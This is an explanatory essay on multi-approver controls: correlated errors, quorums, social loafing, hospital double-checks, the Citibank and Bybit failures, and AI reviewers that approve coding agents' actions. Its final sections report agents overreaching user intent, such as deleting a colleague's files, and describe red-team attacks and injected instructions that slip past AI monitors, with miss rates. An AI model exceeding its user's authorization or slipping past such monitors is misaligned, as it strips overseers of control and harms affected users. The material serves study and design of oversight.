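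Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to estimate how often one human error follows another. Their standard method, from 1983, has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites these levels as a single formula, which reduces to the formula above if both people have the same miss rate.

| Dependence | ρ | Two approvers catch, at 13.6% each | Two approvers catch, at 90% each |
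|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25.4% | 99.0% |
| Low | 0.05 | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 23.7% | 97.7% |
| High | 0.5 | 19.5% | 94.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 13.6% | 90.0% |

Correlation matters most for careful approvers. At 90% each, high dependence raises the share of frauds that both miss from 1% to 5.5%.

The engineers who set these levels had no documented basis for the values, and the industry has used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using students who operated a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two occasions when both actions failed. The same student performed both actions in each pair, so the results don't show how two managers would influence each other, and the value of 0.5 is an illustration.

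Anthropic's results give one measured correlation, although it is between people and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer missed 116 commands. If the testers' judgments had been independent of the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only 6. The correlation is about 0.09, more than half the highest possible value here, which was about 0.14. The maximum is that low because one reviewer caught far more than the other, so their misses couldn't match perfectly.

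Approvers' errors may also become correlated because they defer to the same person. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates models in which voters follow an opinion leader into correlation coefficients. In a simple case, two managers each independently copy the finance director's view half the time and otherwise judge alone, and all three have the same miss rate. Both managers copy the director a quarter of the time, so the correlation between the two managers' errors is 0.25.

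Approvers' errors can also be negatively correlated, which helps. If one manager is good at spotting changed accounts and the other at spotting inflated amounts, each tends to catch what the other misses. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same benefit in majority votes.

With three or more approvers, knowing the correlation between each pair is not enough to calculate the group's catch rate. Suppose three managers each catch half of all frauds, and no two of them have correlated misses. If all three judge independently, 12.5% of frauds get past all of them. But with the same individual catch rates and pairwise correlations, that share could also be 25%, or zero. A company that wants to know how well three approvers work together has to test all three on the same requests.

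### When any two of five will do

For an m-of-n quorum, let p now be the probability that each person approves a given request. The probability that one particular set of j people approves and the others refuse is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) ways to choose j people from n, and the request passes if j is at least m. If the approvers judge independently, the probability that it passes is therefore:

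Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for j = m, m + 1, …, n

Suppose a gate asks all five people in a 2-of-5 pool, and refusals don't count as vetoes. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a harmful request fails only if nobody approves it or exactly one person does:

0.136⁵ + 5 × 0.864 × 0.136⁴ ≈ 0.0015

If any two people from a pool of five can approve the request, it passes about 99.85% of the time. It passes 86.4% of the time with a single approver, and 74.6% of the time if two named people must both agree. The pool of five is therefore worse than a single approver, because the agent needs to find only two people who miss the problem.

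The 13.6% catch rate in the table is measured, while the 90% catch rate, the 3% rate of wrongly refusing good requests and the 90% availability are illustrative. The columns on harmful and good requests assume that every approver answers.

| Rule | Harmful request passes, at 13.6% | Harmful request passes, at 90% | Good request stopped | Enough people available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 86.4% | 10% | 3% | 90% |
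| Two named people, both must agree | 74.6% | 1% | 5.9% | 81% |
| 2-of-3, no veto | 95.0% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 97.2% |
| 2-of-5, no veto | 99.85% | 8.1% | Under 0.001% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5, no veto | 98.0% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 99.1% |
| Five people, all must agree | 48.1% | 0.001% | 14.1% | 59.0% |

A 2-of-3 pool without a veto stops more harmful requests than a single approver only if each person catches more than half of them. For a 2-of-5 pool, each person must catch more than about 87%. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that, with the same quorum, a larger group is more likely to accept any proposal, good or bad. It also shows that the best quorum grows with the group, but by less than the number of people added.

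### What a veto changes

With a veto, one refusal ends the request. If the gate waits for all five people to answer, a 2-of-5 pool with a veto works like requiring all five to approve. At the measured catch rate, a harmful request then passes 48.1% of the time.

If the gate acts as soon as it has two approvals, only the first two answers matter. The probability that both are approvals and the request passes is 74.6%, the same as for two named people. This assumes that fast and slow approvers are equally careful, which is doubtful. Two managers might approve within seconds while a third is still on the phone to the supplier. A short minimum wait before the payment goes out would give the third manager time to refuse.

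Real systems differ on whether one approver can veto a request. At Snowflake, one rejection ends the request. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes a pool of five approvers with a threshold of three, in which the system runs the action as soon as the third person approves. The system counts a missing answer as a rejection, but no rejection, whether explicit or missing, stops an action that has reached its threshold. Conga, a business software company, has a setting that determines whether one rejection cancels the remaining requests or approval continues while a quorum is still possible.

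If a company turns on the veto, any approver can hold up work. Without a veto, blocking an action that needs m of n approvers takes n − m + 1 people, which is four in a 2-of-5 pool. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group, and suggested choosing the numbers so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

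### Good requests refused by mistake

If two approvers each wrongly refuse 3% of good requests, both approve 0.97² = 94.1%, so together they stop 5.9%. The 3% is only an example. Claude Code's users reject 3% of all permission prompts, but some of those rejections are correct, so the figure isn't a measured rate of mistakes.

The volunteers who used the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused harmless requests much more often. On average, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of the harmless ones. If two such people judged independently and both had to approve, they would approve only 5.9% of the unsafe requests, but they would also stop 26% of the harmless ones.

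Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose one in a thousand requests to pay $480,000 is fraudulent, and a fraud loses the whole sum. At the 13.6% catch rate, the first manager misses 86.4% of frauds and the second catches 13.6% of those, or 11.8% of all frauds. This saves an average of about $56 per request. The second manager also wrongly refuses about 2.9% of requests. If each wrong refusal costs $100 in phone calls and delay, that averages about $3 per request, leaving $53 to pay for the second manager's time.

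For $900 payments with the same fraud rate, the second manager saves only 11 cents per request and still costs $3 in wrongful refusals. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, derive the general condition. A second review is worth having if, among the projects on which two reviewers would disagree, the losses from bad ones outweigh the gains from good ones. This condition ignores the cost of the review itself, which in their model keeps organizations from adding reviewers until they make no mistakes.

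### Finding enough people

If each manager is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, two named managers are both available 0.9² = 81% of the time. With three managers, at least two are available 97.2% of the time, which is the sum of the 72.9% when all three are available and the 24.3% when exactly two are. Absences cluster around holidays, so the real figures will probably be lower.

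An approver is available if they answer before the deadline. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* gives a deadline of 24 hours and counts anyone who has failed to respond in two or more sessions as inactive. A manager who answers 90% of requests within a day may answer far fewer within 15 minutes. Companies can measure availability, for example with the test requests announced in AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026), which check whether approvers are active and reachable.

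AWS requires at least three approvers in a team and at least two approvals, so its smallest team is 2-of-3. Such a team can still approve a request when one person is absent, but without a veto it can also approve one that a member has refused. A company can avoid this weakness by asking two managers and letting a third replace one who is absent, but never one who has refused. At least two of the three are available 97.2% of the time, and a harmful request still needs approval from both people who answer.

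### Mistakes and betrayal

A second approver who catches few mistakes can still make deliberate fraud harder, because a dishonest manager can no longer act alone. Shamir gives the example of a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures, so a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. When m approvals are required, a dishonest approver needs m − 1 accomplices to be certain of success, and a clerk who cannot approve needs m. Giving some people extra votes can remove this protection. In a variant Shamir describes, the company's president holds three shares of the signing key and can sign alone.

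The same reasoning applies to stolen accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one approver's account, independently of the others. Requiring two named approvers cuts the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%. A 2-of-5 pool cuts it only to about 0.1%, because the attacker can use any of ten possible pairs. The pool is still about ten times safer than a single approver against this attack, although it is worse at catching mistakes.

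However, a quorum doesn't ensure that approvers understand what they are approving, so a dishonest manager can rely on an inattentive colleague instead of an accomplice. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a manager who needs one named colleague's approval will get it 86.4% of the time. In a 2-of-5 pool without a veto, at least one of the other four will approve 99.97% of the time.

Even a careless colleague makes repeated fraud riskier. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. If a dishonest manager submitted one false invoice a month for that long, a colleague who catches 13.6% of false invoices would have an 83% chance of refusing at least one of the twelve. The real chance is probably lower, because someone who has accepted a false supplier once may accept it again out of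 habit.

Collusion is common among the frauds that examiners uncover. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases in ACFE's survey. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups can get around controls more easily, but larger thefts may also need more people. The figures leave out frauds abandoned for lack of an accomplice, so they don't measure how many frauds a two-person rule prevents. Many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers, who can make a false invoice more convincing but can't approve it.

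Enlarging the pool of approvers gives a dishonest manager more potential accomplices. Two people can form one colluding pair, five can form ten, and twenty can form 190. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* makes a similar point about guards, who committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database.

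## What happens when several people check the same thing

People often try less hard when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The usual formulas leave this effect out because they treat each approver's catch rate as fixed. If a manager refuses half of all fraudulent payments when working alone, the formulas use the same rate when a colleague checks the payments too.

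One explanation is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the result. A manager who believes that a careful colleague will catch any fraud has less reason to read the contract.

### Two people who each do less

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. The participants ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. They had to open two readings to check any of its 144 diagnoses.

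Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that a diagnosis would count as checked if either of them checked it. The researchers told this second group that only the team's result mattered.

| Who did the checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
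| The pair together | 125 |
| A pair working as hard as people alone (calculated) | About 137 |

The last row assumes that the two people choose independently which diagnoses to check. The real pairs did 169 checks between them and covered only 13 more diagnoses than one person did, a difference that may be due to chance. The automated system never failed during this experiment, so the results show how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

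*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared people who monitored automation in pairs with people who did it alone. People in pairs who expected the researchers to judge only the team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Other people in pairs, who expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, monitored about as well as people working alone, and together each pair found more failures than one person.

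A 25% drop in each approver's catch rate does the most damage when the approvers are good. Suppose a manager working alone catches 90% of frauds, and sharing the job reduces this to 67.5%. Two such managers, judging independently, would catch 1 − 0.325² = 89.4%, slightly less than one manager alone. If a manager alone catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the pair still improves on that after the same drop, catching 19.4%. With a 25% drop, adding a second manager helps only if one alone would catch less than about 89%. The 25% figure comes from a simulated control task, so the loss in a finance department could be larger or smaller.

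Skitka also found no significant benefit from adding a second person. The flight simulation that tested training and reminders compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot solved multiplication problems and helped watch for events. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

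On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Having a co-pilot, unlike training about specific errors, did not significantly change either number. If two students had each missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six.

The co-pilots could not press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to get the pilot to act. A second manager with a veto can refuse a payment directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about an adviser who watches someone work than about an approver with a veto.

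### What changes when the second person sees the first decision

Approvers usually answer at different times, so a company has to decide whether the second one can see the first one's answer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments on this question that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants inspected chemicals for quality, one after the other, while doing two other tasks.

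Second inspectors who could see the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects, and they did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Neither inspector loafed when the second could not see the first's results. Pairs still found more defects than single inspectors in both experiments.

Similarly, in an older proofreading experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had checked the document, but not after an unreliable one. A company that pairs its most respected manager with a newer one may therefore gain little from the newer manager's review, especially if the respected manager always answers first.

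In the 2024 study, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched simulated breast scans for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Each block of 80 images contained nine targets. People working alone found an average of 3.58 targets per block (40%), and pairs who could not see each other's marks found 6.38 (71%). Two people working independently at the solo rate would together have found about 65%, so these pairs did no worse for sharing the job.

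In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a partner but were placed by a script. The script marked every target correctly for three blocks, then missed all nine targets in the last block. The second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of those nine, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone.

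Seeing a colleague's answer therefore did less harm when people had only one job. But the experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. A manager who answers approval requests between meetings is probably more like the busy inspectors in the 2022 study.

### Double-checks in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines, so researchers can study how such a rule works once it is routine. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The second nurse had to check the order, the dose and the calculation without hearing the first nurse's answers.

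| What happened when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The second nurse checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| The first nurse gave the second some of the details | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| The nurses did part of the check or none of it | 231 | 6.5% |

Two nurses took part in almost every check, as the rule required, but a nurse who says "This is 5 milligrams of morphine" has told her colleague what to expect to see. Doses with a double-check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. These counts include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, whether or not a child was harmed. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the 95% interval ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

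There were only 36 independent checks, so these figures provide almost no evidence about whether such checks work. A written policy may not be enough to make checks independent. The hospital's policy explained each step and included a flow chart, but nurses still shared their answers. Approval software has an advantage over a written policy because it can hide the first manager's answer from the second, although it can't stop them from talking.

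Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. Those 416 had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Inexperienced nurses asked more often, so they may have been asking when they were unsure. Nurses may also have had more time on those occasions, which would have reduced errors even without a check. Either way, a company loses little by letting a manager request a second opinion on a payment when the rules don't require one.

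Each check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this added up to roughly 133 hours of nursing a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

Other research on medicines is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of those three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. Outside healthcare, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

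That verdict is a little too bleak for the evidence overall, since pairs did better in several of Cymek's experiments. The findings suggest that a second checker does not automatically help, and that how a company organizes the two checks can matter as much as having them.

### Where a second checker does help

The clearest benefit comes from a simulation in which emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a patient with sepsis. ECRI's *Independent double checks* reports how often the nurses caught two planted errors:

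| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

Anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial, but a wrong dose is harder to catch because the second nurse has to redo the calculation. Two-thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse by hurrying a first nurse who had doubts or telling her that everything was fine. The simulation involved only 43 pairs of nurses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

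*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 participants working in pairs. They identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked together. They were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse a situation.

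For the $480,000 payment, comparing the account number with the one in the contract is a matching task, while deciding whether the supplier's story about changing banks makes sense is an analytical task. A second manager will probably add more to the matching task than to the analytical one, so it helps to turn as much of the review as possible into specific comparisons.

Cymek's scans suggest that a second person can also help by looking where the first did not. People working alone examined 89% of each image, while pairs together examined 98%. Several participants found each target, so none was impossible to see, and many misses must have been lapses that a different person would not repeat. Results from real breast screening are more mixed. According to Cymek, some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and in yet another the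 extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

### When every approver relies on the same mistake

A second person can correct a lapse of attention, but not a mistaken belief that both people share. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that defeats several supposedly separate checks.

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics maker Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. The payment had gone through "six-eye" approval, in which one person enters a transaction, another checks it and a third approves it.

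A federal court later explained how all three people had missed the error. To pay the interest, Citibank's loan software required staff to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. This meant changing three settings, but all three people believed that changing one was enough. An on-screen warning that money would leave the bank did not include the amount.

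Each of the three could have carefully compared the settings with what they believed to be correct and found that everything matched. A fourth approver with the same belief would have agreed with them. But somebody who knew nothing about the software could have stopped the payment if the screen had shown "This will send $900 million to outside accounts", because the bank expected to send less than 1% of that.

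Some lenders returned the money sent by mistake, but others kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) lists settlements with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 had a different common cause. Bybit kept some of its reserves in a wallet that could send money only if several people signed. Investigators found that attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed each transfer. The page showed a routine transfer while the signers' devices signed something else, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

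Each Bybit signer had a separate key, so the rule that one person can't act alone worked as intended. But the signers all relied on one display to see what they were signing, and anyone who controlled it could mislead them all. In both cases, the approvers' errors were almost perfectly correlated, so the extra approvals added almost no protection.

After a failure, it can be hard to tell whether reviewers loafed or their errors had a shared cause. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because workers had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem because each one relied on the others. They might also have relied on the same faulty information, in which case fewer reviewers would have done no better.

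### Can more approvers make a gate less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways that adding backups can backfire, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes much of his argument.

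An extra component can cause a failure that destroys the others. An additional engine may keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it may also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. Adding an approver creates a similar danger if the role comes with other powers. For example, if every approver can also reset colleagues' accounts, adding a fifth approver gives attackers a fifth account from which they could take over the other four.

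Sagan's name for social loafing is "social shirking". Engineers can overlook it because redundant machine parts don't know about each other, whereas people do.

The remaining danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Engineers had raised doubts about the main seal the night before. Sagan argues that managers at the company that built the rocket stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them of the backup seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk, so the backup may have been only part of the reason.

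A company could make the same mistake by adding a third approver and then raising its agent's payment limit from $50,000 to $500,000. It might also stop phoning suppliers because three people now look at each payment. If the phone calls caught more fraud than the third approver does, the company would be worse off.

How much shirking reduces safety depends on how quickly effort falls as the group grows. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compares Sagan's assumption with milder ones. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The milder models instead multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each model.

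| People | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third person makes things slightly worse, and six people achieve nothing. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that everyone stops working. With multiplication, the benefit levels off after three or four people. Two people are better than one in all three versions, so the case for a second approver is stronger than the case for a sixth.

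Bunn also points out that a larger group can make some protections possible, since a site with very few guards may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. No public data established how strongly shirking affected real guards, so Bunn suggested measuring it in exercises with mock attackers. A company could run a similar test by planting requests and comparing how many get past one, two and three approvers.

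*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms by simulating a generic security system. Common-cause failures could make security fall as guards were added, and shirking wasted resources and made the common-cause problem worse. Taking more risks did not by itself produce a backfire. The simulation was built on assumptions about how people would behave, so it can show which combinations are dangerous but not how common they are.

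A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that dedicated workers defeat controls that stop them doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. If a company requires four approvals for routine payments, its managers may start lending each other their PINs so that suppliers get paid on time. The gate would then record four approvals for a payment that only one person had looked at.

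### Keeping approvers independent

The most useful remedy for shared mistakes is to give approvers different sources of information. For the $480,000 payment, one manager could compare the account number with the signed contract while another phones the supplier. Neither should start from the agent's summary. If both managers opened the same supplier record, a clerk who had edited it could deceive both. For a payment like Citibank's, one approver could check the settings while another works out, without seeing them, how much money should leave the bank. The gate would hold the payment if the two amounts differed.

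The order of requests can reveal the first decision even when the gate hides it. If the gate sends the request to the treasurer only after the purchasing manager has approved it, the treasurer knows that the manager approved. The gate can avoid this by asking both at once and revealing neither answer until both have responded.

This seems to conflict with Schrock's advice to show each approver the earlier decisions when people must approve a high-value action in a set order. A company can do both by having the treasurer record an answer before the gate shows the manager's decision. The treasurer then signs or refuses. If the two disagree, they should discuss why, since a manager who refuses may know something that the treasurer doesn't.

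Personal accountability has the best experimental support as a remedy for loafing. Cymek's 2018 experiments support it, and *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that people in pairs loafed less when they expected individual feedback. A signature alone may not create that expectation, because managers might assume nobody will look at their approvals separately. The company could send both managers the same planted fraud, even if one has already refused it, and give each a private result. It should also count wrongful refusals, or managers could protect themselves by refusing anything unusual.

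These experiments lasted one session, and the participants expected feedback but had not yet received any. It is unknown whether the effect survives years of routine approvals.

Giving approvers different roles also makes loafing less likely, because people try harder when their work doesn't duplicate someone else's. But then only one person checks each question. If the treasurer misses a changed account number, the manager is unlikely to catch it, because the manager was only confirming the delivery. The company can divide most of the work and still have both people check the few details that matter most, such as the account number.

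Separate devices protect the managers' keys, but two phones that load the same approval page still depend on that one page, as the signers' devices did at Bybit. For its largest payments, a company could have one manager review the details on the company's approval page and the other review them in the bank's app. An attacker would then have to tamper with two separately built systems in the same way. Both systems still need to get the details from the payment the bank will actually send, because if they copy the agent's description, both can be wrong.

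## AI reviewers as a filter or substitute for human approvers

Companies can also have a second AI system, called an AI reviewer, judge an agent's proposed actions. They can fit the reviewer into an approval gate in three ways.

An AI reviewer can act as a filter, approving routine requests and passing risky ones to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small AI model checked each action, approved about 90% of them, and sent anything sensitive to a person through a chat app.

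The AI reviewer can instead count as one of the required approvers, so a payment that needs two approvals could go ahead once one manager and the AI approve it. Or it can replace the human approver altogether. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes such a mode in the coding agent Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent gains no new permissions.

| Role of the AI reviewer | What people still decide | If the AI misses a harmful request |
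|---|---|---|
| Filter | Only the requests it passes on | The action runs, and no person sees the request |
| One of the required approvers | Every request | A person can still refuse |
| Substitute | Usually nothing | The action runs, and no person sees the request |

Substituting an AI reviewer for the human approver saves the most human attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex could take 9,280 of them without asking because they stayed inside a restricted area of the computer. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user about the other 3. Users had 3 requests to answer instead of 720, but the 713 approvals depended entirely on the AI reviewer.

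### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode also substitutes for human approvers. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and newer versions extend that default to every plan.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies any fixed rules the user or company has written. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting a website, go to the AI reviewer.

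The reviewer has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through whatever the first flagged, to clear false alarms. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
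|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also does not read the output of the agent's tools, which keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

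This has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4127, the reviewer may have no way to tell whose job that is. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

### What auto mode refuses and when it asks

By default, auto mode blocks many actions, including changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, merging a pull request that no human has approved, and approving Claude's own pull request. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the agent may overwrite a project's history if the user specifically asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

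A "hard deny" is a block that the user's instructions cannot override. The built-in one covers sending private data or secrets outside the company, and companies can add others. To go ahead anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a hard deny works only if the AI reviewer recognizes what the action does. In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. For an action that must never happen, a company can write a fixed deny rule, which takes effect before the AI reviewer checks the action.

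After a block, Claude usually tries another approach, and the user can approve the blocked action from a list. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, then resumes auto mode once the user approves the action. If the agent runs unattended, there is often no user to ask, so the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict.

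Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I review". The AI reviewer can lose such a limit when the software shortens a long conversation, so a written rule is safer.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

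These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions would contain serious harm. Manual approval would then look slightly safer.

Users also choose their mode, and some pick manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, the agent has more chances to damage something important in manual sessions. But in auto mode it works longer between interruptions, which gives it more time to do harm.

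Even under manual approval, some commands run without a person seeing them, because many users have written rules that let commands run without asking. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is reasonable evidence about how people actually use the two modes, but it doesn't show that the AI reviewer does better than someone who reads each request carefully.

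### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the user's project. Apollo then tested the new version on both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

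Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the shared attacks, so the unseen ones are a better test. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 attacks, the new one would miss about 8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

However, Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary work. The miss rate could also be higher against a determined attacker who studies the improved reviewer and looks for new weaknesses.

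Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative on that point. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time with its AI reviewer, although the restricted area may account for some of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published these figures.

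Willison describes an attack that might still get past the reviewer, because installing the malicious software package would look like a routine step in setting up a project's tests. Willison therefore prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can reach in the first place.

### When the agent and the reviewer lack the same fact

AI reviewers did much worse when the user's request was harmless but vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three products' AI reviewers approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

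In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Some belonged to a colleague, and the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting the colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Neither could have known the rule, because the request didn't mention it. The same was true of 132 of the 143 forbidden actions.

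The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | After adding the limits | Permitted actions blocked | After adding the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
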